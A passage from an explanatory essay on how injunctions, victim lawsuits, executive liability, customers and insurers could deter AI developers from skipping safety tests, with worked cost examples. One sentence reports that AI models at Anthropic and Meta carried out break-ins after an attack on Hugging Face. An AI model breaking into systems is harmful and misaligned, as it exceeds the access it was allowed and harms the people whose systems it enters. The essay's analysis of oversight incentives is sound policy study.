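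An order to stop work can cost much more. In September 2026 Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The guardrails would include independent oversight, according to *La Floride demande une injonction pour empêcher OpenAI de poursuivre le développement*. If an order delayed the model in the example by three months, the company would lose about $125 million in profit. A 3% chance of such an order deters gains of up to $3.75 million, more than 40 times as much as the highest Illinois fine for a single violation. A competitor might also overtake the company during the delay.

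Courts may be reluctant to go that far, just as the regulator in Gujarat seldom closed plants that were only slightly over the limit. A narrower order could be easier to obtain, for example one that forbids a company to run a particular kind of test until an outsider has checked the environment. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or go further and restrict or withdraw a model.

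In response to Florida's request, OpenAI said it had already suspended training of its most advanced models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. It may have stopped because its managers were alarmed, feared lawsuits, or both. A company that has already stopped training loses little from an order to stop, but it loses much more if the order is still in force when it wants to resume.

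### Lawsuits by victims, and losses in the market

People who suffer harm can sue a developer even though they can't enforce the frontier AI laws. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released a model too early despite internal warnings. If the court agrees, a written warning to the company could be expensive for it.

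An auditor's report can be such a document, so it adds to the expected cost of ignoring a problem. But it also gives the company a reason to redact the finding or to prefer an auditor who does not write it down. Employers in New York had a similar reason not to publish unfavourable bias audits. These suits also require an injured person, so they can deter a developer from releasing a product that is likely to hurt its users but do little to deter it from skipping a test when nobody happens to be hurt as a result.

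Some lawsuits seek to hold decision-makers personally liable. The Florida Attorney General, for example, is trying to hold Altman liable for harm to people in the state. If that succeeds, executives elsewhere will have more reason to read an auditor's warnings, because they could no longer rely on shareholders to pay all the damages. It would probably have less influence on a manager several levels below who is responsible for the test but would never be named in a complaint.

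Customers could punish a violation faster than any court. The National Law Review advises businesses that buy AI services to ask for audit summaries and prompt notice of safety incidents. A bank with such a contract might switch to another supplier after a bad audit. Suppose the company in the example would lose 1% of its revenue, $200 million, if an auditor published a serious finding. If there is a 20% chance that she notices the problem and a 50% chance that she then reports it, the expected loss is $20 million. If a quarter of that revenue is profit, the company expects to lose $5 million in profit even if no regulator acts.

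The 1% is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero. Customers can respond only to findings they can see and understand, and they may not be able to tell from a redacted summary whether a deviation was trivial. They also need a better developer to switch to. Within days of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models, so a customer who left OpenAI over the attack would have had trouble finding a leading developer with no such incident.

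Insurers could impose a similar penalty by charging a developer more after a bad audit or refusing to cover one that hasn't been audited. They have money at stake and can demand documents before they sign a contract. But to price a risk sensibly, an insurer needs some idea of how often losses occur, and its experience with other kinds of insurance can't show how often a weaker safety test leads to a catastrophe. It may end up asking for the same visible evidence as everybody else, such as a published framework and a clean audit report.
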